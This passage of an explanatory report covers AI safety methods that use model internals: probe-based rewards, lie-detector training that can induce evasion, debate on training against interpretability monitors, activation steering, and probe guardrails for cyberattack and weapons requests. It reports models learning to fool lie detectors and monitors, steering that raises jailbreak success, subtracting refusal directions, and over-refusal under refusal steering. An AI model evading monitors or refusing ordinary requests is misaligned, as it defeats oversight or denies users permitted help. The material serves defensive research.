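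Without the probes, false claims fell from about 17.5 to 15.8 per answer. The total number of claims stayed at about 63, so the model did not improve just by making fewer claims. Its MMLU score fell by two points, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one.

The trained model backs down too readily. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model stood by it 29–44% of the time. The trained model almost never did, which is unsurprising because standing by a claim earned no reward. It backed down from a true claim about once per answer, and the 58% figure counts each case as a new error. About 3% of answers went badly wrong. In one, the model discussed a real court case, then said it had never heard of the case and kept retracting its own statements.

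Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064, or 3.5 cents for each of 9.8 million attempts. But training the probes required Gemini to grade about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price, that adds roughly $23,000 and reduces the saving on a first run from about 90-fold to about 13-fold. Later runs could avoid this expense by reusing the probes.

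It is less clear whether the reward had to come from activations. Prasad and colleagues also asked Gemma to score its own corrections in words. When the probes selected the best of 256 attempts by the original model, the selected corrections resolved 34% of the false claims that the system had caught, compared with 22% when Gemma's written scores were used. In an earlier version of the project, RL with the written scores made the model hallucinate more. But the probes had been trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma had only a prompt. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary text classifier on the same grades. Gemini also judged the final results, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes undetected, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

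### Reward honesty with a lie detector

Probe-based rewards are harder to use successfully when human reviewers prefer a false answer. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) imagined a developer with a few careful reviewers and many quick ones, who prefer lies they don't notice. The developer uses a lie detector to choose which answers the careful reviewers see.

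The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app's internal log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer says no. The researchers trained a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B to detect lies, using 5% of the data. A truthful answer scored 1, a detected lie scored −1, and an undetected lie scored 2. These scores determined how often simulated reviewers preferred each answer, and the reviewers chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

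Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these preferences with either DPO or GRPO. GRPO compares groups of the model's own answers, as in the example with four corrections, and takes its rewards from a reward model trained on the preferences. DPO learns only from the fixed pairs. Three things went with honest models:

- *An accurate detector.* With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the GRPO model's answers were deceptive.
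- *A training method that explores less.* DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the rate was 15%.
- *Staying close to an honest model.* A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's predictions move away from those of a reference model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, strengthening this penalty brought GRPO's deception rate towards zero. When it caught about 91%, the penalty mattered much less.

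When these conditions don't hold, a model trained against a detector can learn to satisfy the detector without the behaviour improving.

The DPO results are less impressive compared with the original Llama model, which gave deceptive answers to 22% of the same questions. DPO mostly prevented the faulty preferences from making the model worse. Catching 91% of lies meant wrongly flagging about 1% of truthful answers, and catching more than 99% meant wrongly flagging over 10% of them. A detector built from SAE features did worse than the linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.903 compared with 0.993.

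Choosing answers for careful review at random might also have worked here. Half of the answers in the dataset were lies, so the detector sent a large share of all answers to careful reviewers. Cundy and Gleave calculate that the same number of careful reviews, assigned at random, would also have made lying unprofitable on average. A detector has a clearer advantage over random selection when lies are rare.

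Prasad and colleagues got good results with a method that, like GRPO, learns from the model's own attempts. One possible reason is that a false correction their probe missed received no more reward than a true one, whereas in Cundy and Gleave's set-up an undetected lie received twice as much reward as the truth. Neither study varied these relative rewards, but the comparison suggests that a developer should worry more about a detector's mistakes when the rest of the reward favours the bad behaviour.

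### Whether to train on internal signals at all

Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, reports a common belief among AI safety researchers that using interpretability in training is "the most forbidden technique". Researchers who hold this belief would rather reserve interpretability for checking models that have never been trained on its signals.

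A reply to Nanda's post makes the main argument against training on activations. A developer who trains only on a model's behaviour can still look for hidden problems in its written reasoning or its activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the warning signs disappear, it is hard to tell whether the problem has gone too. The same commenter expects companies to use any technique that seems to work unless somebody proves that it damages monitoring, when the companies should have to prove that it doesn't.

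Nanda replies that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are worse than others. Internal measures might capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. He also doubts that interpretability is dependable enough yet to serve as a test set, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. But he is wary of retraining a probe repeatedly during RL, because this could teach the model to form representations that no probe can read. He supports the research but doesn't claim that developers should use the results in their most capable models.

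Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests a compromise in which developers train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Training tools have to use little compute, but tests before deployment can be slow and thorough. The two sets may still share weaknesses, because many current tools make similar assumptions about how models represent concepts. The essay therefore favours more flexible tools for testing, such as models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

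Researchers also disagree about whether using a probe as an RL reward avoids the problem. The alternative, adding the probe's score to the training loss and computing gradients through the probe, directly teaches the model to change the activations that the probe reads. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026) argues that an RL reward creates no direct pressure to write the same text with different activations. It concedes that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because models have learned to fool monitors of their written reasoning without gradients through those monitors. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* objects that RL still optimises against the probe. Both points can be true, because an RL reward removes one way of fooling the probe, but the model can still find text that misleads it.

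Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes chose corrections equally well using activations from the trained model or the original. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the study, takes this as a sign that changing behaviour is much easier than changing representations. That conclusion seems too strong, because the probes read a frozen copy during training, so the model was not rewarded for changing its own representations.

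The case for training on internal signals seems strongest for properties like factual accuracy, where a developer can check the result by other means. It is much weaker for deception, because independent evidence of deception is scarce and losing a good detector would therefore do more harm.

### Check with a probe that training never used

A developer who does train on a probe can keep a second one out of training. Suppose, with invented figures, that two probes each catch 80% of false claims and wrongly flag 10% of true ones. If a share *f* of claims is false, each probe should flag:

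0.8f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.7f

At first, 30% of the model's claims are false, so each probe flags 31%. The developer uses one probe as the reward, holds out the other, and has people check 200 claims after training. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| | Flagged by reward probe | Flagged by held-out probe | False when checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| Outcome A | 12% | 17% | 10% |
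| Outcome B | 12% | 30% | 28% |
| Outcome C | 12% | 13% | 28% |

The reward probe gives the same result in all three outcomes. Solving 0.1 + 0.7f = 0.12 gives an estimate that only 3% of claims are still false. In outcome A, the held-out probe's estimate is 10%, so the model has improved, though less than the reward implies. In outcome B, its estimate is 29%, which shows that the reward no longer reflects how often the model makes false claims. In outcome C, its estimate is 4%, but human checkers find that 28% of claims are false. Both probes now miss the same errors, which is more likely if they were trained on similar examples.

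The held-out probe is still useful because it can score every checkpoint with little compute, while people check a small sample to confirm that it still works. If the developer uses its score to decide when to stop training or which model to keep, the probe is no longer fully independent, and the final check needs another probe or fresh human labels.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained Gemma 3 1B against one set of toxicity probes and tested it with others. Toxicity probes stayed more accurate after DPO based on the probes than after DPO based on an ordinary classifier. Where accuracy fell, training new probes on the finished model often restored it. It therefore makes sense to hold back some labelled examples for training new probes, as well as a probe, although toxicity in a small model is probably easier to detect than deception in a large one.

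## Steer a deployed model by changing its activations

Most of the measures so far affect the model's weights. A developer can also change the model's activations each time it answers, without changing the weights, which researchers call activation steering. Steering needs no further training and is easy to switch off. But the developer has to keep applying it for as long as the model is in use, and it can change answers that were already fine.

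In 2023, Turner and colleagues steered a model's sentiment with a vector computed from prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues extended this to vectors averaged over many pairs of examples, a method called contrastive activation addition. But Tan and colleagues found that many behaviours barely respond to steering, and that on some inputs a vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

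### The procedure

A developer who wants to steer a model goes through five steps:

1. Collect contrasting examples. To make models more compliant, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer.
2. Run the examples through the model and compute a direction, usually with the difference-in-means method.
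3. Choose a layer and a strength. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer on harmless prompts and kept those where the vector had a strong effect.
4. Change the activations at that layer for every token, including the tokens that the model writes itself.
5. Compare the steered and unsteered models on the target behaviour, attack success, over-refusal and general ability.

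The fourth step can take several forms. If h is the activation and d a direction of length one, then h · d is the activation's score along the direction, and the options are:

- add the direction: h + αd
- remove it: h − (h · d)d
- set the score to a fixed value z: h + (z − h · d)d
- keep the score above a floor τ: h + max(0, τ − h · d)d
- keep the score below a ceiling τ: h − max(0, h · d − τ)d

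The table shows what each does to an activation with a score of 2 and to one with a score of 6.

| Change | Score of 2 becomes | Score of 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 units | 5 | 9 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | 0 |
| Set the score to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Floor of 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Ceiling of 5 | 2 | 5 |

If scores above 5 are normal, adding 3 units corrects the first activation but also raises the second, which was already normal, well above its original score. The floor corrects only the first.

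### Constant steering and how much of it to use

The simplest design adds or subtracts the same vector for every request. The main difficulty is choosing the strength. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested three strengths in the toxicity experiment described earlier. For the model trained on 10% toxic data, the table shows how much each increase in strength changed toxicity on ToxiGen (out of 100) and prediction error on ordinary web text.

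| Increase in strength | Fall in toxicity | Rise in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None to weak | 33.2 | 0.03 |
| Weak to medium | 8.1 | 0.20 |
| Medium to strong | 5.6 | 0.38 |

Weak steering removes two-thirds of the toxicity with almost no increase in prediction error. After that, each further point of toxicity reduction raises prediction error more than 20 times as much, and the last increase in strength has an even worse tradeoff. Toxicity keeps falling as steering gets stronger, so a developer who looked only at the safety score would choose the strongest setting. Most developers should probably use weak steering.

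When steering is used to strengthen refusals, the first side effect is likely to be over-refusal. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) added refusal vectors to Tülu 3 8B, an open model, at whole-number strengths up to 8, and recorded the lowest strength at which the model refused each harmless request. For a vector built from all of their safety data, the median was 1 on OR-Bench (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones), 3 on XSTest and 5 on Alpaca's everyday instructions. At a strength of 5, then, the model probably refuses about half of all ordinary requests, and it would already be hard to use for anything sensitive at much lower strengths.

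These numbers apply only to one model, layer and vector. A strength of 5 means five units of length, and activations in another model or at another layer may be much longer or shorter.

### Steer only when a condition is met

Conditional steering is meant to leave ordinary requests unaffected. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a 2025 paper, describes a version with two directions. The first is used to detect a kind of request, such as a harmful one, and adding the second makes the model refuse. The developer adds the second only when the model's activation matches the first closely enough.

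In the earlier two-number model, adding one unit of the direction to every activation made the model refuse both the disguised harmful request and Harmless C. If the developer adds the unit only when a request scores above the cut-off of 4.7, the model still refuses the disguised request, which scores about 5.3. Harmless C scores 2.8, so its activation is unchanged and the model answers it.

The condition that triggers steering is in effect a probe, so conditional steering misses whatever the probe misses. When the probe does identify a harmful request, a guardrail can return a fixed refusal, which is simpler than steering and can't come out garbled. Conditional steering makes more sense when the developer wants something other than a refusal, such as a careful reply to a user in distress.

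### Keep a model close to its usual persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a kind of conditional steering for this purpose. They start from the idea that a chat model has learned to play many characters, and that post-training makes it default to one of them, the helpful Assistant. They measured how far a model had moved from that default as follows:

1. They told the model to play each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and collected 1,200 answers per role to a shared list of questions.
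2. A judge model discarded the answers that did not express the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.
3. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the average activation of the model answering as itself. The result is the Assistant Axis.

They then followed the model's score along this axis in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The score stayed in the normal range when the user wanted help with code or writing, but fell steadily in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

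A low score makes bad behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The score correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn (|r| = 0.39 to 0.52). "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but only "demon" makes the model much more harmful.

Constant steering towards the Assistant made jailbreaks that assign the model a persona less effective. The model usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Lu and colleagues' main proposal, *activation capping*, is a gentler method that applies the floor from the list above to the score along the axis. Suppose the axis is (0.6, 0.8), the floor is 5, and an activation is (3, 2). Its score is 3.4, so capping adds 1.6 units of the axis and moves it to (3.96, 3.28), which scores 5.

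Capping a single layer did little, so the researchers capped several adjacent layers. They tried different ranges of layers and set the floor at the 1st, 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of the scores in their role-playing data. A floor at the 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and ability when applied to layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. With these settings, harmful answers to 1,100 persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests, covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, did not fall overall, and a few settings slightly improved some of them. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped model recognised the signs of distress.

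This is probably the most encouraging result for run-time steering, but the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering, depending on the model. After a 60% reduction, roughly a quarter to a third of attempts would still succeed. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and ability tests on which they report the result, which tends to inflate it.

The four tests may also miss capping's most likely drawback, because none covers fiction or role-play and none measures over-refusal. Requests to write in a particular voice were among those that moved models away from the Assistant, and a novelist might want the model to move that way. Lu and colleagues also note that the 25th percentile is close to the Assistant's own average score. If so, many normal activations must fall below the floor, and capping will nudge those too.

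The floor may need separate calibration for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares Qwen 3 32B's default state in different languages with the English floor and reports that English thresholds do not transfer. If a language's normal state lies below the English floor, capping would constantly push the model even when nothing is wrong. If the normal state lies far above the floor, the model could drift a long way before capping had any effect.

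### Raise or lower SAE features

A developer can also steer with the features of a sparse autoencoder. To change a feature's activity from a to a′, the developer replaces the activation h with h + (a′ − a)f, where f is the feature's direction. Setting a′ to zero switches the feature off. The developer can choose features by their labels instead of collecting contrasting examples, but still has to test each feature.

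Two experiments described earlier suggest that steering can work. One subtracted the features behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and the other amplified the feature for commands in Gemma 2 2B. But both were designed to explain a behaviour, not to test a setting that a developer could leave on for all users.

Steering a feature can also change behaviour that the feature's label doesn't describe. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues amplified features that mediate refusal. The model resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on ordinary benchmarks, including on safe inputs unrelated to refusal. Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with SAE features, or even with random directions, can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, even when the directions weren't chosen to do so.

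Other methods change the residual stream indirectly by changing the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Lee and colleagues list shifting attention towards relevant tokens as one strategy for improving safety. Suppose a safety rule in the developer's instructions receives 10% of the attention in one head. Multiplying the weight on every token outside the rule by 0.1 and rescaling the total to 100% raises the rule's share to about 53%. This could help when a long conversation draws attention away from an instruction. However, the developer must know which tokens matter, and the method doesn't address harms that the instructions don't mention.

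### Steering for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals

Xiong and colleagues steered three open chat models towards two goals that many developers would share: refusing fewer harmless requests, and writing valid JSON, a data format that other programs can read. They then gave the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, without any jailbreak. The table shows two of the results.

| Steering goal | Model | Intended effect | Harmful requests answered |
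|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Llama 3 8B | Harmless requests refused: 2% to 0% | 2% to 38.5% |
| JSON format | Llama 2 7B | Valid JSON: 61% to 74% | 0% to 11.5% |

The first result is alarming but not very surprising, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed and should weaken refusals of every kind. The vector also had little benefit to outweigh that harm, since Llama 3 hardly ever refused harmless requests without it. The JSON result is more worrying, because none of that vector's training examples concerned safety, and a developer would have little reason to run a safety test after making such a change.

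Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack on Llama 2 succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Success rates rose for two other attacks too, but Xiong and colleagues tried those on only 50 requests. The JSON vector added two or three successes there, which could be chance.

Li and colleagues ran a broader audit on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Without a jailbreak, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. The direction of the change was sometimes hard to guess from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models less safe, as one might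 expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them safer.

A test at low steering strength can easily miss the side effect, which can grow much faster than the strength. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards three traits. Averaged across the traits, attack success on harmful requests with no jailbreak rose by 0.4 percentage points at a strength of 0.5, 8.0 at 1, and 24.4 at 1.5.

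### Why this happens

Xiong and colleagues base their explanation on the earlier finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A JSON vector makes the model more likely to begin with a curly bracket, and a compliance vector makes it more likely to begin with "Sure". Either way, the model skips the opening that usually leads to a refusal. Consistent with this explanation, steering changed the models' predictions most in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests.

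They also found that steering moved the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of one late layer's activations, about 60% of the harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side with either vector. They drew the map with t-SNE, which distorts distances, so this is weaker evidence and the exact percentage doesn't mean much.

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that is easier to check. A steering vector is rarely exactly perpendicular to the refusal direction. If it points slightly against that direction, adding it also subtracts some of the refusal direction from the model's activations. They compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on the success rate of one simple jailbreak. In five of the six models, the similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the effect. In the smallest model,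 there was no relationship.

The slope was steep in the larger models. In Qwen2.5 14B, each 0.1 drop in a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction was associated with an extra 18 percentage points of attack success per unit of steering strength. Vectors that pointed along the refusal direction also made Qwen models refuse more harmless requests, while those that pointed against it made them refuse fewer.

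A developer can compute this similarity in seconds, before generating any text, so it is a useful warning sign. It can't replace a safety test, because it failed on one of six models and the relationship was clearest for the jailbreak that Li and colleagues chose to report.

### Repair the steering vector

Overlap with the refusal direction may cause the damage, so Li and colleagues subtracted each steering vector's component along that direction before steering. This typically reduced the change in attack success by only 15% to 25%.

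That improvement is surprisingly small, given how well the refusal direction predicted the damage. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, and a vector that overlaps with one of them may overlap with the others too. Later layers may also turn the repaired vector back into something that weakens refusals.

Li and Kasneci therefore let an optimisation procedure find the direction to remove. They call the method CAST, confusingly also the usual abbreviation for conditional activation steering. If v is the steering vector and r is a direction of length one, the repaired vector is:

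repaired vector = v − (v · r)r

The procedure adjusts r so that the steered model is at least as likely as the unsteered one to begin a refusal when it gets a harmful request. The adjusted vector must also keep roughly its original effect on the target trait, and it must not make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

The table shows the average attack success rate over three traits and seven conditions, six of which were jailbreaks.

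| Steering vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repair also remained effective against three jailbreak methods not used in the procedure. As measured by a judge model, the repaired vectors' intended effect ranged from 88% of the original on the larger Qwen model to 113% on Llama.

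Both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering, so the procedure must do more than undo the damage from steering. An invented example shows how it could. The steering vector is (−1, 2), where the first number represents refusal and the second represents the trait the developer wants. Removing the refusal direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, 2), which neither adds nor removes refusal. Removing r = (−0.8, 0.6) instead leaves (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.3, 1.8) when scaled back to the original length. This vector keeps most of the trait and also adds refusal.

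On XSTest, the repaired vectors, which add refusal, raised the rate of needless refusals by at most 3.2 percentage points over the unsteered model. The constraints were needed to keep this increase small. In a test on Llama, needless refusals rose by 13 points when Li and Kasneci dropped the constraint on harmless requests, and by 50 points when they dropped both constraints.

This is the strongest remedy so far, although the main evidence covers three traits in three fairly small models. It also requires harmful prompts and a new optimisation for each steering vector. Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler approach, mixing harmful prompts into the examples used to compute the compliance vector. They report that this reduced the side effects and preserved the benefits, but describe the study as preliminary.

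*Genesis Steering* addresses a different weakness, the choice of examples. Bodin and colleagues argue that a refusal vector should come from the model's own fine-tuning data, because the model learned to refuse from that data. They built vectors from seven safety datasets, three of which had been part of Tülu 3's training. They measured steerability, the share of requests on which at least one steering strength produced the intended switch between refusing and complying, averaged over both directions of the switch. Steerability was 0.92 to 0.99 for the three training datasets and 0.73 to 0.98 for the other four.

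The paper's controls suggest that the three datasets did better because of their quality, not because the model had been trained on them. The same three also did better on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not known to have been trained on any of the seven, and their average advantage was slightly larger there (0.09 compared with 0.07). One of the datasets, CoCoNot, also had examples that Tülu 3's developers left out of training, and these worked as well as the ones they used. This is a reason for developers to compare several sets of examples, whether or not the model was trained on them.

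Steerability also overstates how well every vector would work in deployment, because it counts a success at any steering strength, while a deployed model normally uses one. The study measured how far steering could shift refusals and how often it produced broken text, so it doesn't show whether better examples reduce the side effects that Xiong and Li found.

### Who can steer a model

Steering requires access to the activations, so only whoever runs the model can do it. This includes the developer of a closed model and anyone who downloads and runs an open one. A company that uses a closed model through a text interface can change the prompt but not the activations, unless the provider offers steering as a feature.

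Run-time steering can safeguard models that the developer hosts, but it offers less protection for open models. A user who runs the weights can leave out the developer's steering, or subtract the refusal direction and steer the model towards harm.

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude in which it had amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. This was a demonstration of interpretability, not a safety measure, but it showed that a company can serve a steered model to many users. It also showed how thoroughly one feature can take over answers to unrelated questions when it is amplified too strongly.

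Steering is harder to use for safety in a product. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that bringing capping into production was still an open challenge. The main difficulty is that the three models they studied were open, had no mixture-of-experts design and did not reason before answering, unlike many models now in wide use. A developer would have to find the axis, layers and floor again for each new model. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, since capping needs only one score and at most one vector addition per token at each capped layer. Xiong and colleagues advise treating any steering vector like a software patch and repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, layers or strength change.

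## Screen requests and answers with probes

Unlike steering, a guardrail does not change the model's activations. Many guardrails are language models that read every request and answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the guardrail is as capable as the model it protects, screening everything could double the cost of a service.

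A probe needs far less compute because it reuses activations the protected model has already produced. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B on the same token would take about 8 billion.

### Train a probe to recognise attacks

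Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to screen for because they look a lot like those of security staff, who ask how a past breach worked or have the model look for holes in their own code.

The training set had only about 3,200 prompts. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attack prompts, and most of the harmless examples came from real user traffic with personal information removed. Each prompt is labelled as an attack or harmless, but the label doesn't show which tokens make a prompt an attack, so the probe has to learn that from the examples.

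The researchers took the activations from a single layer, halfway through the model. Other teams have chosen differently:

- McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested several layers of Llama 3.3 70B and settled on layer 31 of 80.
- Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, read a layer 95% of the way through.
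- Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers, and found that using fewer layers let more attacks through.

Nobody has compared these choices on one task, so a developer should test several. Activations from one layer fit on disk, so a developer can compute them once and try many probe designs quickly, but loading saved activations from all the layers takes longer than recomputing them.

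### Combine the token scores

A prompt has one activation per token, so the probe produces a score for every token and must combine them into one score for the prompt. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of doing this:

- *Mean*: average the scores of all the tokens.
- *Attention*: take a weighted average. The probe learns from the activations how much weight each token should get.
- *Maximum*: use only the highest score.
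- *Maximum of rolling means*: average the scores within every stretch of, say, ten consecutive tokens, and use the highest average.

An example with invented figures shows why this choice matters. Ordinary tokens score −1, each of the ten tokens in a harmful passage scores 4, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above 0. The attention probe weights a high-scoring token 50 times as heavily as an ordinary one. The last prompt is harmless but contains one token that scores 5.

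| Prompt | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Maximum of rolling means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 20 tokens | 1.5 | 3.9 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful, 10,000 tokens | −1.0 | −0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless, 10,000 tokens | −1.0 | −1.0 | 5 | −0.4 |

In the short prompt, the mean is (10 × 4 − 10 × 1) / 20 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. In the long one, the same passage sits among 9,990 ordinary tokens, so the mean is (40 − 9,990) / 10,000, or about −1, and the probe misses it. Attention gives the passage extra weight, so it takes more ordinary tokens to outweigh it, but a long enough prompt still will. The maximum catches the passage in a prompt of any length, but it also flags the harmless prompt because of one token. Only the rolling means classify all three prompts correctly.

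The results for Gemini follow the same pattern. The long prompts in these tests, some close to a million tokens, consist mostly of harmless code. Every probe except the version in the fifth row was trained only on much shorter prompts.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
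| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The probe in the fourth row, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, uses attention weights within each ten-token stretch. It has ten sets of weights, called heads, and adds up their results. Extra heads can increase false alarms. A 20-head version of the maximum probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

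Training on long prompts also fixes the attention probe, but it took 22 times as much compute. The rolling means give most of the same benefit without the extra compute.

The overall error is a weighted average over nine kinds of test, not the share of requests the classifier gets wrong. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. These weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic, but another developer might reasonably choose different ones.

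A probe's design affected its error more than the random starting values used in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different starting values and kept the one that did best on validation data. For a typical design, this lowered the overall error by 0.3 percentage points compared with the median run. The gap between the best and the simplest design was 3.9 points. They also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, try about 2,500 designs. The search independently arrived at taking the maximum, and its final design did about as well as the selected probe.

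The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that build up over several turns of conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### Why a low false alarm rate may still be too high

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service gets one million requests and 100 of them are attacks. A probe that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so more than 99% of its flags would be false alarms.

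The developer could raise the probe's threshold. In the second row of the table, this cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%, but the probe catches only 70% of attacks. In the third row, the developer keeps the original threshold and has a language model check whatever the probe flags. The language model confirms 90% of the attacks it checks and 2% of the false alarms.

| Illustrative set-up | Attacks caught | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are right |
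|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 1% false alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe, 0.1% false alarms | 70 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Probe, then language model | 81 | 200 | 29% |

The language model reads only 10,089 requests, about 1% of the traffic. The combination refuses far fewer harmless requests than either version of the probe alone and still catches 81 attacks.

In testing, the probe selected for Gemini wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. If the probe could refuse requests by itself, it would needlessly refuse about 7,000 of every million such requests. When a flag only triggers a second check, the same errors use some extra computing power and users never notice them.

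### Let a language model decide the uncertain cases

A guardrail that combines classifiers in this way is called a cascade. The one that Kramár and colleagues tested uses two thresholds:

1. If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, allow the request.
2. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, flag it.
3. If the score is in between, ask a language model and accept its decision.

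To choose the thresholds, a developer can start with the language model classifying every case in a validation set, then reassign cases to the probe from both ends of the probe's score range. The lowest-scoring cases are classified as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as attacks. If reassigning the 1,000 lowest-scoring cases would add one error and reassigning the 1,000 highest-scoring ones would add 20, the developer reassigns the lowest-scoring cases first. Reassigning cases sometimes reduces the number of errors, because the probe correctly classifies some cases that the language model gets wrong. Accuracy is highest at the thresholds beyond which reassigning more cases would only add errors.

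The probe alone costs over 10,000 times less than having Gemini 2.5 Flash read every prompt. When the probe classifies the clear cases and sends the rest, about 8%, to Flash, the error is lower than with either alone. (An appendix to the paper gives the share as about 3% for the same set-up.) This combination saves much less than using only the probe, since sending 8% of prompts to Flash costs about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

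The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The uncertainty ranges for most of these set-ups overlap. The paper's headline chart labels the probe as better than the language models, but Flash has the lower error in the full results, 2.0% against 2.6%. When the researchers counted missed attacks a fifth as much, the order reversed, with an error of 0.9% for the selected probe and 1.3% for Flash. A developer who cares mainly about not annoying ordinary users would probably prefer the probe, and one who cares more about missed attacks would prefer Flash or a cascade.

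### Check the answer while the model writes it

Kramár and colleagues screened only prompts. Anthropic's guardrail, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, also screens the model's answers. It is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers used one language model to check the request and another to check the answer. Some answers look innocent unless you know what the user asked, so Anthropic switched to an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. The exchange classifier was harder to get around, but it took 50% more compute.

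They then made it cheaper in two steps. The first was a cascade in which a small language model screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the second, a linear probe replaced the small model. The final version works like this:

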